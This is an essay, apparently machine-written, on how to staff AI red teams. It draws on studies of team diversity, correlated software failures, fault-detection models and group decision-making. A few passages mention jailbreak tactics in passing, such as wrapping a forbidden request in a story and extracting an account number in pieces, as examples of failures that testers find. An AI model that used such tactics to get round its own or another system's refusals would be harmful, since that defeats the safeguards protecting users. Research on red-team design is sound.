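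Red teamers who work separately all start at the same time, as in a tournament rather than a relay, but a red team keeps all their results instead of only the best one. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments to compare people who work one after another with people who work alone and submit their best answer. The better arrangement depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. The independent solvers here also competed to supply one answer, so neither study measures how many different things a group finds.

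Real employers rarely choose between nine top scorers and nine names from a hat. The supplement by Grim and colleagues tests teams of nine that combine the two, with jumps up to 12:

- In relay, at smoothing factors above 8, each additional top performer improves the team until it has about seven or eight. Teams with one or two random members do better than a team made up entirely of top performers.
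- In a tournament, every mixed team beats both the all-best and the all-random team at every level of smoothness. Teams with three or four top performers do best, and adding more makes the result worse.

The supplement reports similar results for roughly half-and-half teams when jumps run up to 24. Of the findings from the ring, this one suits hiring best, because the employer does not need to know how smooth the problem is. An employer that fills most posts by score and keeps a few for people who work differently would do reasonably well in either arrangement. Grim and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test on people, and the right proportion changes with the way a team works.

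### Randomness or range

Thompson reproduced the random team's win but denies that diversity is the reason for it. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm, and she thinks the simulation is one more example. She reasons that if diversity caused the random team's success, a team with the greatest possible diversity should do better still. She built several such teams of ten, using Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and each did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

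The weakness is in how Hong and Page measure diversity. They compare two agents position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same three jumps. A team can therefore get the maximum score with a narrow set of methods. Suppose jumps run from 1 to 20 and a team consists of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5) and so on up to (10, 1, 2). No two members have the same jump in any position, so the team gets the maximum score, but it never tries a jump longer than 10. A random team of ten would have, on average, about sixteen of the twenty jumps.

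Grim and colleagues therefore built teams to include as many different jumps as possible. They picked the first member at random, then chose each new member to repeat as few of the team's existing jumps as possible. These teams beat random teams at every level of smoothness, in relay and in tournament. Grim and colleagues conclude that random teams do well because they contain a wide range of jumps, not because they are random. Their co-author Daniel Singer adds in a separate 2019 paper, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, that recent research on complexity undermines Thompson's appeal to randomness. According to Grim and colleagues, Singer also shows that diverse teams are indisputably stronger than random ones on some measures of diversity.

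Thompson's printed data support them. She lists the ten best agents from one of her runs, with jumps up to 20, and ten random agents. The two teams have similar totals on Hong and Page's measure, 120 and 131 out of a possible 135. But the best agents have ten different jumps between them, and the random agents have nineteen.

Grim and colleagues have the better argument about the cause, but Thompson is still right that Hong and Page's "diversity" is an arbitrary label for a number that does not track what helps. For an employer, a random draw is only a crude way to get a range of methods. An employer that can see which methods applicants use can do better by choosing for range directly. But in the model, when agents work in relay and the smoothing factor is above 8, a team of eight random agents and one top performer beats the team built for the widest range.

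### Stairways and yes-or-no decisions

Smoothing is one way to give a problem structure. In *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021) used another, because they thought the original task was too bare to represent ability. They kept the random heights but added a "stairway", a sequence of points that rises steadily for an agent with the right jumps. For example, a stairway with steps of 5 and 12 rewards an agent that has both jumps. An agent that knows the right sequence can climb far above the random heights, much as a chemist can follow a synthesis that a layperson would abandon at the second stage.

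On stairways that need three different jumps, the high-ability team generally wins. Its advantage shrinks as teams grow and is no longer significant above ten members, because random teams again have nearly every jump. Large random teams have a slight advantage when the stairway needs more kinds of jump. Team size had a similar effect on the smoothed rings. Because the two problems have quite different shapes, this agreement makes the finding more credible than either result alone.

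The 2022 paper also tests a different model, the one that Page mostly uses to explain the benefits of cognitive diversity. In this model, a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions. Twenty decisions allow about a million solutions, each with a random value. An agent has a few "flipsets", each of which reverses certain decisions. With three decisions, for example, the flipset 001 reverses the third and turns 101 into 100. Reijula and Kuorikoski found no systematic difference between random and high-ability teams when searches began at random points and the order of the flipsets varied. The high-ability team did better when it started from the same point as the individual tests and kept the same order, because it was repeating the task on which its members had been selected, not because they had a general advantage.

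Reijula and Kuorikoski attribute the absence of a diversity effect to how few solutions an agent can reach. Using a flipset twice cancels it, so four flipsets lead to at most sixteen solutions. This explanation is incomplete, since by the same arithmetic a fifth flipset can double that number. Whatever the cause, Hong and Page's conclusion does not hold when the model is changed to better match their own description of problem solving.

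In the same model, a new member can contribute more than the previous one did because methods combine. With one flipset per agent, this happened in 23% of cases for teams of three and 12% for teams of eight, but on average each new member added less than the one before. Reijula and Kuorikoski add that a manager who already knew which methods would help should hire for those, and that diversity for its own sake would then be a poor strategy.

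### Which kind of problem AI failures resemble

Some AI failures probably behave like points on a smooth ring. A tester trying to talk a chatbot out of a refusal may notice the refusals getting shorter or more apologetic, and continue in the same direction. If wrapping a forbidden request in a story works for one topic, it may well work for twenty others. A tester with this kind of transferable skill deserves a high score.

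Other failures give no warning. A medical chatbot may give the right dose for 300 drugs and the wrong one for the next. A pharmacist could find that error, and the skill carries over to other pharmacy questions, but it might be no advantage in looking for leaked addresses or insults in Yoruba. AI failures are therefore unlikely to share one degree of smoothness, and the value of a high test score to an employer probably depends on how closely the test matches the job.

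Developers could measure this the way Grim and colleagues did. They would give the same testers two different systems, or two sets of tasks on one system, and correlate the numbers of failures found. Suppose one tester scores two standard deviations above the average on the first set. If the correlation is 0.16, as on random rings, the best prediction for the second set is only 0.32 standard deviations above the average, and ranking applicants by score is little better than choosing at random. If the correlation is 0.98, the prediction is 1.96. Developers would need to repeat the measurement regularly, because they fix the failures that testers report, and a trick that won first place last year may no longer work.

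A high correlation would justify testing applicants one by one, but the rings with a smoothing factor of 1 show that it would not justify hiring the nine with the highest scores. To see how much the high scorers duplicate each other, the developer has to record which failures each applicant finds and compare the lists.

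## When a different tester adds more than a similar one

Two testers who each find half of a system's failures could together find anything from half of them to all of them. If their misses are independent, meaning that one tester is no more or less likely to miss a failure that the other missed, the second should find half of what the first missed, for a total of 75%. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out when estimates that assume independence are too high and when they are too low. Their model counts the separate faults that people find in a program, so it suits red teaming better than Hong and Page's models, in which a team looks for one best solution. The model grew out of research on whether programmers who work separately make the same mistakes.

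### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. This doesn't work when most versions fail on the same input. Advocates of the technique assumed this would be rare because versions written separately would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23,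 including those six, gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 127 expected if their failures had been independent.

Programmers at different universities and with different levels of experience still made the same mistakes, some of them subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer's program had several faults in common with other programs.

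Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. A later repeat with AI systems as the programmers gave a similar result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 48 acceptable programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

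Shared mistakes reduce the value of a second version but don't eliminate it. Voting in threes made Knight and Leveson's programs about ten times as reliable on average, according to a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), *Modelling software design diversity*. When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment, voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the possible gain such groups achieve. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Groups of three programs from several models achieved 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, compared with 27% for groups of three from a single model. Varying the prompt made little difference. However, groups of five from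 a single model were fully correct more often than groups from several models (94% against 91%), although voting helped them less. Nogueira and colleagues point out that strong programs with similar failures can be reliable as a group even when combining them adds little.

Two testers who miss the same failure are like two programs that get the same input wrong. But a red team needs only one member to find the failure, whereas a vote among programs is right only if the majority are.

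### Why a second similar tester disappoints

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs written separately can fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too.

The effect can be very large when the hard inputs are rare. In an invented example in the 2001 review, 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

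Littlewood and colleagues apply the same idea to the search for faults. Their central concept is the difficulty function, which gives the probability that a particular search method misses each fault. For a red team, it gives the probability that a tester of a certain type misses each failure.

Suppose a chatbot has two equally common kinds of failure, leaks of private data and errors in medical advice. Tester A misses 20% of the leaks and 80% of the medical errors, or 50% of all failures. Two testers like A would both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the leaks and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the medical errors, or 34% of all failures. Together they would find 66%, not the 75% expected if their misses were independent across all failures.

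The shortfall follows from the definition of variance, which measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. If *a* is the probability that A misses a given failure, two testers like A both miss it with probability *a*². Averaged over all failures,

average of *a*² = (average of *a*)² + variance of *a*.

In the example, this is 0.34 = 0.25 + 0.09. The 0.25 is the prediction from independence, and the 0.09 is the variance, which is the penalty for hiring the same type of tester twice. A variance is never negative, so the prediction is never too high. It is exact only if every failure is equally hard for that type of tester to find, which Littlewood and colleagues think never happens with a real method.

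### Why a different tester can beat the prediction

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, which may have trouble with different inputs. They showed that two such programs could in theory fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same is true of testers. Suppose tester B is the reverse of A, missing 80% of the leaks and 20% of the medical errors. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of each kind, so they cover 84%. Five testers like A would cover slightly less, 83.6%.

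If *b* is the probability that B misses a given failure, then

average of *ab* = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*.

Covariance is positive when failures that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. Here it is −0.09, so the pair misses 16% rather than the 25% it would miss if the covariance were zero.

The 2001 review reports that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of programs and found it positive in Knight and Leveson's data but negative in another experiment, which the review describes as "rather a contrived one". According to the review, there is no apparent way to justify assuming a negative correlation for a real pair of programs. Littlewood and colleagues are more hopeful about fault-finding, since different methods can target different types of fault.

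### Choosing between a similar tester and a different one

B is as able as A in this example, but an applicant who differs from A may be much weaker. The table adds two teams. One has two stronger testers of A's type, who each miss 10% of the leaks and 70% of the medical errors. The other pairs A with a weak version of B, who misses 90% of the leaks and 70% of the medical errors.

| Team | Leaks missed by both | Medical errors missed by both | Coverage |
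|---|---|---|---|
| A and another A | 4% | 64% | 66% |
| A and B | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| Two stronger testers like A | 1% | 49% | 75% |
| A and a weak B | 18% | 56% | 63% |

The two stronger testers do better than two ordinary A testers but worse than A paired with B. The weak B differs from A and is better at finding medical errors, but still adds less than another A would.

To see why, suppose the chatbot has 50 failures of each kind. A can be expected to leave 10 leaks and 40 medical errors unfound, and the second tester can add to the total only by finding some of those 50. Another A would miss 34 of them, B would miss 16, and the weak B would miss 37. So B adds more than a second A when B misses less, on average, of what A is likely to miss. In symbols, the condition is

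average of *ab* < average of *a*².

A second tester's overall score can therefore be a poor guide to how much that tester would add. If the weak B missed 62.5% of the medical errors instead of 70%, B would add exactly as much as another A, even though B alone finds only 24% of all failures and A finds 50%. The employer needs to know how well applicants do on the failures the current team tends to miss.

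Negative covariance is not enough by itself. The weak B's misses have a negative covariance with A's (−0.03), but that advantage is too small to make up for the lower ability. Some algebra separates the two effects:

share missed by A and B = average of the shares missed by two As and by two Bs − half the average of (*a* − *b*)².

Littlewood and colleagues measure how diverse two methods are by the average of (*a* − *b*)². This cannot be negative, so a mixed pair never misses more than the average of the two matched pairs. With the weak B, two As miss 34% and two Bs miss 65%, an average of 49.5%. Diversity brings the mixed pair 12.5 points below that average, to 37%, but two As still miss less.

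If two testers of type A would do as well as two of type B, a mixed pair must therefore do better than either. The same holds for larger teams. An employer who is filling five posts from three types of tester, and has no reason to favour any type, will do better with a 2-2-1 split than with 3-1-1. This advantage applies to pooled search, where only one tester needs to find a problem. For two-out-of-three votes, Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule, and the 2001 review states that mixing methods can make the vote less reliable.

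The best pair may not include either of the best individuals. The 2001 review makes this point about methods of writing programs, and it can also apply to testers. Suppose two generalists each miss 40% of leaks and 40% of medical errors. Each finds 60% of the failures alone, and together they find 84%. A specialist who misses 5% of the leaks and 95% of the medical errors finds only 50% alone, but 95% when paired with the opposite specialist. Two specialists of the same type find only 55%, so an employer that hires specialists has to check that their specialties differ.

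In a footnote to the review, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a manager could fill the same role in two programming teams with people who are good at handling different kinds of input, though they call the practical difficulties obvious. They are more confident about reviews of a system's requirements, where they think the theory justifies using staff with diverse expertise.

### What the model assumes

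All of these calculations assume that whether one tester finds a particular failure doesn't affect whether another does. This is a weaker assumption than the one behind the 75% guess, because under it two testers can still miss many of the same failures, as they might if both are bad at finding medical errors.

Real testers can easily break even this weaker assumption. They will duplicate each other more than the model predicts if they discuss their results every evening and pursue the same leads, and less if they agree that one will look for leaks and the other for medical errors. The model fits testers who work separately and do not plan together.

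The results are also averages. A "tester like A" is someone picked at random from everyone who searches in A's way, so a particular pair may do better or worse than the average. To use the formula, an employer would have to estimate the miss rates from pilot tests, because nobody knows them for a new system.

### Code checkers and functional testers

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an experiment on railway-signalling software. Fieldwork at signalling contractors had suggested that people who read the code and people who test how the program behaves typically find different faults. But the contractors' staff and projects also differed, so the researchers simulated both tasks in a laboratory.

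They recruited 88 computer science students and taught all of them the principles of railway signalling. Half then trained in code checking and half in functional testing. Each participant examined two programs, and each program contained eight faults that the researchers had taken from the fieldwork and that either method could in principle find. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 functional testers. Littlewood and colleagues leave out the other 25 participants without saying why.

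Some faults were much harder for one group than for the other. In the second program, 94% of the functional testers and 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 28% of the functional testers and 81% of the checkers missed another. One can calculate the expected coverage of different pairs of testers from the proportions for all 16 faults.

| Pair | First program | Second program | Both programs |
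|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 76.5% | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| Two functional testers | 71.8% | 67.1% | 69.4% |
| One of each | 80.1% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| One of each, if independent | 80.6% | 78.3% | 79.4% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs. A functional tester alone found fewer faults on average than a checker (52% against 57%), but found more of the faults a checker missed than a second checker would have. On the first program the covariance was slightly positive, so the mixed pair did a little worse than it would have under independence, though it still beat both matched pairs.

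These figures support the model's central claim but do not test its predictions about teams, because no two participants' lists were combined. Experiments that pool the finds of real testers are better evidence on that point. The participants were also students looking for a few planted faults. Both groups studied computer science, and the known difference between them was their training and method. The results therefore support assigning people different methods, but they provide no information about differences in age, gender or nationality.

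Most developers will never see the same fault often enough to estimate how hard it is to find, so Littlewood and colleagues also group the faults into classes. Four of the 16 involved labels for the routes that trains take through sections of track. Checkers missed 70% of these route faults and 33% of the others, while functional testers missed 29% and 55%. A developer who can estimate how common each class is in a new program can use these rates to predict what share of its faults each group would miss.

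Littlewood and colleagues give a doubtful example of a matched pair beating a mixed pair despite negative covariance. For a program with equal numbers of each fault class, they predict that two functional testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%. Matched pairs can win in this way, as the weak B shows, but this prediction uses class averages. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, such averages ignore differences in difficulty within each class and so make matched pairs look better than they are. With the same equal weights but the miss rates for individual faults, two functional testers miss about 23% and the mixed pair still misses about 19%. An employer that compares testers by broad categories of failure, such as "privacy" or "medical", is likely to make the same error and underestimate the value of a different tester.

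### Finding many failures and removing the harmful ones

Coverage counts every failure equally, but some do far more damage than others. The 2001 review cites Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A tester who specialised in such faults could report dozens and make almost no difference to the system's users.

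Littlewood and colleagues derive every result twice, first weighting each fault by how likely it is to be present, then by how often it makes the program fail in use. The variance and covariance formulas stay the same, but the best team can depend on which weighting is used.

The same method works if the weights represent harm. Suppose the chatbot's medical errors cause 90% of all the harm and its leaks cause 10%. The expected share of the harm that comes from failures the team misses is then:

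- 58% for two testers like A
- 16% for A and B
- 10% for two testers like B

The mixed pair finds the most failures, but two testers who are both good at finding medical errors prevent more harm. So a developer worried mainly about one kind of failure may have good reason to hire several people with the same specialty.

This version of the model also assumes that the developer removes every fault that anyone finds. That assumption is less likely to hold for a chatbot than for signalling software, because a chatbot that has learned to refuse one request may still comply with a reworded version.

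### Specialists, generalists and defenders

Geller and Misiurewicz reach similar conclusions with a different model, in which each person has a certain strength in each skill and both ability and diversity help a team. On the hardest problems, where only one skill will work, their formula is the same as the one for coverage. Each skill corresponds to a kind of failure, all kinds are equally common, and the team succeeds if either member does. On these problems, a specialist with a strength of 1 in one skill and a generalist with 0.5 in two skills do equally well alone. On easier problems, where any of several skills will work, the specialist does better. They prove that this holds generally for individuals with the same total strength.

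Their security case reverses this result. A defence has to block every line of attack, so someone who can block only one, even with certainty, never stops an attack that uses two. An individual defender therefore does better by being versatile.

The security case does not apply directly to red teamers, because they look for openings rather than block them. If they only need to show that a system can be broken, one success is enough, and the ordinary problem-solving version fits their task better. The defenders' version is the better fit only when the developer wants to find and fix every opening.

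Geller and Misiurewicz also prove that for a typical person in their model and any chosen set of difficulty levels, there could be someone else who does better at exactly those levels and worse at all the others. This complicates any hiring test, because the ranking of two applicants may reverse when an employer makes the test harder, even if neither has learned anything.

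## Studies of diversity and performance in work teams

Littlewood and colleagues' formulas apply to testers who work separately and whose findings are combined afterwards. In most work teams, members talk to each other and produce one result together, so their differences can also cause misunderstandings and conflict. Researchers have measured how diversity relates to performance in thousands of these teams, and on average the relationship is close to zero.

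### What 615 reports found

Lukas Wallrich, who replicated Hong and Page's simulation, also led the largest meta-analysis of this question. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports, which the researchers found by searching in 13 languages. The paper is a registered report, which means reviewers accepted the plan before data collection began. This limited the researchers' freedom to choose the analysis with the most attractive result. They also decided in advance to treat any correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 as too small to matter, because it explains less than 1% of the variation in performance.

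The average correlations for all three kinds of diversity were positive and far below the threshold. The table shows what correlations of this size would mean for a manager if red teams found 100 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two-thirds of teams found between 80 and 120. It gives the expected gain for a team whose diversity is one standard deviation above average. It also gives the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better, assuming that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve.

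| Kind of diversity | Average correlation (95% interval) | Extra failures found | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 (0.001 to 0.026) | 0.3 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | 0.4 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 0.042 (0.025 to 0.058) | 0.8 | 51.3% |
| Threshold for mattering | 0.1 | 2.0 | 53.2% |

If diversity made no difference, every figure in the last column would be 50%. A manager who compared 100 pairs of teams could expect the team with more job-related diversity to perform better in 51 of them, and could not distinguish that result from chance.

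Results vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22. In the invented example, a correlation at the top of that range would mean about four more failures found, and one at the bottom would mean about three fewer. Single studies can therefore support almost any position. In one field experiment they cite, student teams started real companies, and the teams with more varied cognitive abilities did better whatever their average ability. Of two studies of US federal agencies, one associated ethnic diversity with better performance and the other with worse.

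"Cognitive" diversity in this meta-analysis includes differences in education, values, personality and intelligence, as well as in how people represent a problem and search for answers. 60% of the data concern people's level of education or the subject of their degree. Two physicists who attack a chatbot in completely different ways would count as identical by degree subject. The figure of 0.020 is therefore weak evidence about the kind of difference that mattered in the simulations and the model of fault detection.

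The usual way of scoring diversity is also crude. The most common measure, which accounts for 36% of the correlations, is the Blau index. For a team with two categories of people, it is

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²,

where *p* is the share of the team in one category. A team of nine engineers and one lawyer scores 0.18, and a team of five engineers and five lawyers scores 0.50. The index treats all categories as equally far apart, so it gives the same score to a team of nine engineers and one physicist. It contains no information about whether the lawyer knows anything useful for the task. If real differences in knowledge do help, a measure this loosely connected to them will make the benefit look smaller than it is.

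### Complex and creative work

Wallrich and colleagues looked for conditions under which diversity helps more, and they expected a substantial benefit on complex tasks. They defined complexity by the education or professional expertise that the work requires, and counted professional sport as highly complex. Cognitive and job-related diversity had a more positive relationship with performance on complex tasks, but the average correlations stayed below 0.1. Complexity made no significant difference for demographic diversity.

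The results were similar for creative work. The correlation averaged 0.058 in research and development teams and 0.020 in other teams. It was also 0.056 for outcomes that explicitly involved creativity or innovation, compared with 0.020 for other outcomes. Demographic diversity showed no such increase. With a correlation of 0.058, the more diverse of two teams has a 51.8% chance of doing better. Red teaming probably resembles research more than routine production. If so, these results are a slightly stronger reason to vary professions than the overall average, but still a weak one.

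Part of the apparent advantage of job-related diversity may come from how people rate performance. When Wallrich and colleagues used only objective measures, such as a sports team's results, the correlation with performance fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for job-related diversity, rose from 0.014 to 0.025 for demographic diversity, and did not change for cognitive diversity. (The paper prints 0.25 for demographic diversity, but the interval beside it shows that the decimal point is misplaced.) None of these changes was statistically significant. Even so, an employer should hesitate to conclude from the averages that variety in profession is worth three times as much as variety in age or gender.

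The estimate of 0.014 for demographic diversity may also be slightly too high because of selective publication. Significant negative correlations were published only about a third as often as the researchers' model predicted. Almost all the data are correlations from existing teams, so if successful companies recruit more widely because they can afford to, wide recruitment could appear to cause their success.

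*Team creativity/innovation in culturally diverse teams* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) focused on creativity and distinguished surface-level diversity, which covers visible differences such as ethnicity, from deep-level diversity, which covers differences such as values that colleagues discover only by working together. Surface-level diversity was unrelated to creativity overall and negatively related to it on simple tasks. Deep-level diversity was positively related to creativity.

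This fits the view that differences in how people think matter more than differences in how they look, but the benefit of deep-level diversity may not extend beyond creativity. A 2021 meta-analysis listed by Wallrich and colleagues found no link between deep-level diversity and general performance (a correlation of −0.01) and a negative link with good teamwork (−0.13).

Wang and colleagues also found that deep-level diversity was associated with creativity in teams whose members shared a workplace and depended on each other, but not in teams whose members worked on independent tasks. The second result may not apply to pooled search, although red teamers there also work independently, because a rating of a team's creativity does not count how many separate items its members found or how many they found twice. Members who never exchange ideas may also have little opportunity to turn their differences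 into a creative joint product, which pooled search does not require.

### How much of this applies to finding failures

Top management teams supplied 43% of the data in Wallrich and colleagues' meta-analysis, and their performance was usually measured by how the whole company performed. A finance director's unusual background can affect that measure only by changing a decision that in turn affects the company, whereas a red team tester's can affect the team's results through a single prompt that nobody else would have tried.

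Wallrich and colleagues tested two conditions that resemble the distinction between pooled search and joint problem solving. They predicted that diversity would help more when a task rewards many different ideas than when it calls for a single best one. They found no significant difference, but only 90 of their 646 samples had a task description clear enough to use. They also compared tasks by how much team members depend on each other, with tasks in which members just add up their results in the lowest category. Across 539 samples, they again found no significant difference.

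The second test is large enough to take seriously, but it does not measure what a red team needs. A sales team's result is the sum of its members' sales, so two sellers who use the same pitch on different customers both contribute in full. But when two testers use the same prompt, the second adds nothing to the failure the first found. Hardly any of the studies of work teams counted such duplicates.

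Many studies of diversity in work teams did not measure results directly. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) covers 172 studies of what happens inside diverse teams. About 60% of the measures of effectiveness came from surveys, and only 15% were objective results on a task. Team members who fill in a survey cannot report how many failures everyone missed.

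The near-zero averages therefore provide little evidence about whether diversity helps or hurts coverage. They do count against the broader argument that employers should diversify red teams because diverse teams generally perform better. They also apply fairly directly to the parts of red teaming that people do together, such as agreeing on which failures are serious.

### More information and more division

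Psychologists usually explain the weak average effects by two mechanisms that work against each other. Diverse members can bring more information, and a team benefits when they exchange, discuss and combine it (information elaboration). But people also sort colleagues into "us" and "them" (social categorisation). If members of one subgroup distrust another, they may keep quiet or ignore what the others tell them.

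The categorization-elaboration model, which van Knippenberg and colleagues proposed in 2004, connects how team members sort each other into groups with how they exchange information. In this model, sorting harms a team only when it leads to bias, which disrupts the exchange. Suppose a red team has three security engineers and two nurses. If the nurses describe how patients phrase questions and the engineers build attacks around those phrases, the team benefits from the difference. If the engineers dismiss the nurses' examples as "not real attacks", the team wastes time and the nurses may leave.

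If both mechanisms were strong, they could cancel out and leave an average effect close to zero. Two meta-analyses tested for both and found little evidence that diversity increases information elaboration. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, in *It's about the process, not the product*, combined 406 results from 38,304 teams. Demographic diversity was associated with more social categorisation, but they found no support for a relationship with information elaboration. Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, used 218 studies to test both mechanisms in a single statistical model for diversity of gender, age, ethnicity, job function, education and experience. The only significant link was a weak negative one between ethnic diversity and information elaboration, and none of the six kinds of diversity was significantly linked to social categorisation.

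The two meta-analyses differ on whether diversity divides teams, perhaps because Reineke and colleagues left out experiments and virtual teams. Both found that demographic diversity does not reliably increase the exchange of information. There is therefore weak support for the explanation that large benefits and large harms cancel out. Most of the differences recorded in these studies may simply have little effect on the work. However, it is too early to reject the categorization-elaboration model, because Reinert and colleagues found that many studies cite the interplay between its two mechanisms without measuring it as the model requires.

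### Why groups overlook what one member knows

Even a team whose members know different things often fails to use that knowledge. In 1985 the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced an experiment, now called a hidden profile, in which a group has all the facts it needs to pick the best option but no single member does. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates.

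| Candidate | Facts that all three judges know | Facts that only one judge knows | Each judge's own information | All the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 against | 6 in favour, 2 per judge | 2 in favour, 3 against | 6 in favour, 3 against |
| B | 3 in favour | 6 against, 2 per judge | 3 in favour, 2 against | 3 in favour, 6 against |

Candidate A is clearly better, but each judge starts out knowing more good things about B than about A. If the judges vote immediately, they all choose B. They can discover the mistake only by sharing what each of them alone knows, but groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

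Simple probability accounts for part of this tendency. Suppose each of three judges independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one judge knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while the chance for a fact all three know is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In a group of six, the chance rises to 88% for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30% for a fact only one person knows. Larger groups do spend a greater proportion of their discussion on shared information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

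In the original experiment, up to a third of the participants did not prefer the candidate that their information was supposed to favour. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes corrected this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving each characteristic a numerical rating and paying participants for choosing the best candidate. Their groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

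Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of the unique information a group pooled and 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on unique information.

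Under the same assumptions as before, a correlation of 0.56 means that the group that pools more of its unique information makes the better decision 69% of the time, compared with about 51% for the more diverse team. This overstates the benefit of pooling in ordinary work, where much of what only one person knows is irrelevant. Researchers design hidden profiles so that the unique facts decide the answer. But the gap is so large that a manager with a diverse team would probably gain more from getting its members to share what they know than from making the team more diverse.

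In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the best option when they exchanged facts before preferences, and only 7% did when they began with preferences. A red team that meets to decide which of two model versions is safer should therefore go through everyone's findings before anyone recommends a version. Nicholson and colleagues also cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail even if they shared all the facts, because people give more weight to information that agrees with their first opinion. In their own studies, groups shared more information and made better hiring decisions after they imagined that their choice had gone badly wrong and listed possible reasons.

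### Working alone and pooling the results

Red teams can avoid much of this problem by finishing the search before they hold the discussion. Experiments on brainstorming have repeatedly found that people who write down ideas alone and then combine their lists produce more distinct ideas than the same number of people talking in a group. Only one person can speak at a time, so in a one-hour meeting five people average twelve minutes each. While they wait, they forget ideas, decide not to mention them or start thinking of ideas similar to the speaker's. Software engineers face the same choice when they decide whether inspectors should meet.

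Team members who have no contact with each other will repeat what their colleagues have already tried. The blog post *The Surprising Downside of Collaboration in Problem-Solving* summarises an experiment in which teams had 25 minutes to work out the details of an imaginary terrorist attack, such as its target and perpetrators. Highly connected teams gathered 5% more information than the least connected ones because they duplicated fewer searches. But the least connected teams came up with 17.5% more theories and solutions, and were more likely to find the correct one because members copied fewer wrong theories from each other.

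This suggests that a red team could share a list of the prompts its members have already tried but let them form their own theories about why the system fails. This is tentative because the experiment used a puzzle with a correct answer and the blog post is a second-hand account.

Some failures also become visible only when people combine what they have found. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a legal example. Three people all know the same two facts that incriminate a suspect, and each knows a different fact that exonerates the suspect. Each person alone has more incriminating facts than exonerating ones and votes "guilty", but together they have three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. Similarly, one tester might get a chatbot to reveal the first half of a customer's account number and another might get the second half, and neither might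 think the result worth reporting. The testers could discover this leak if they pooled everything odd they saw and someone read the whole list, but they would miss it if they pooled only serious failures.

### Six teams and a widely repeated claim

Many managers probably learned about cognitive diversity from a 2017 *Harvard Business Review* article by Alison Reynolds and David Lewis, also available as Thinkers50's *Teams Solve Problems Faster When They're More Cognitively Diverse*. Resource lists such as the University of Calgary's *Diversity and Inclusion Can Enhance Problem-Solving* include the article. The headline is much stronger than the evidence, which comes from six teams.

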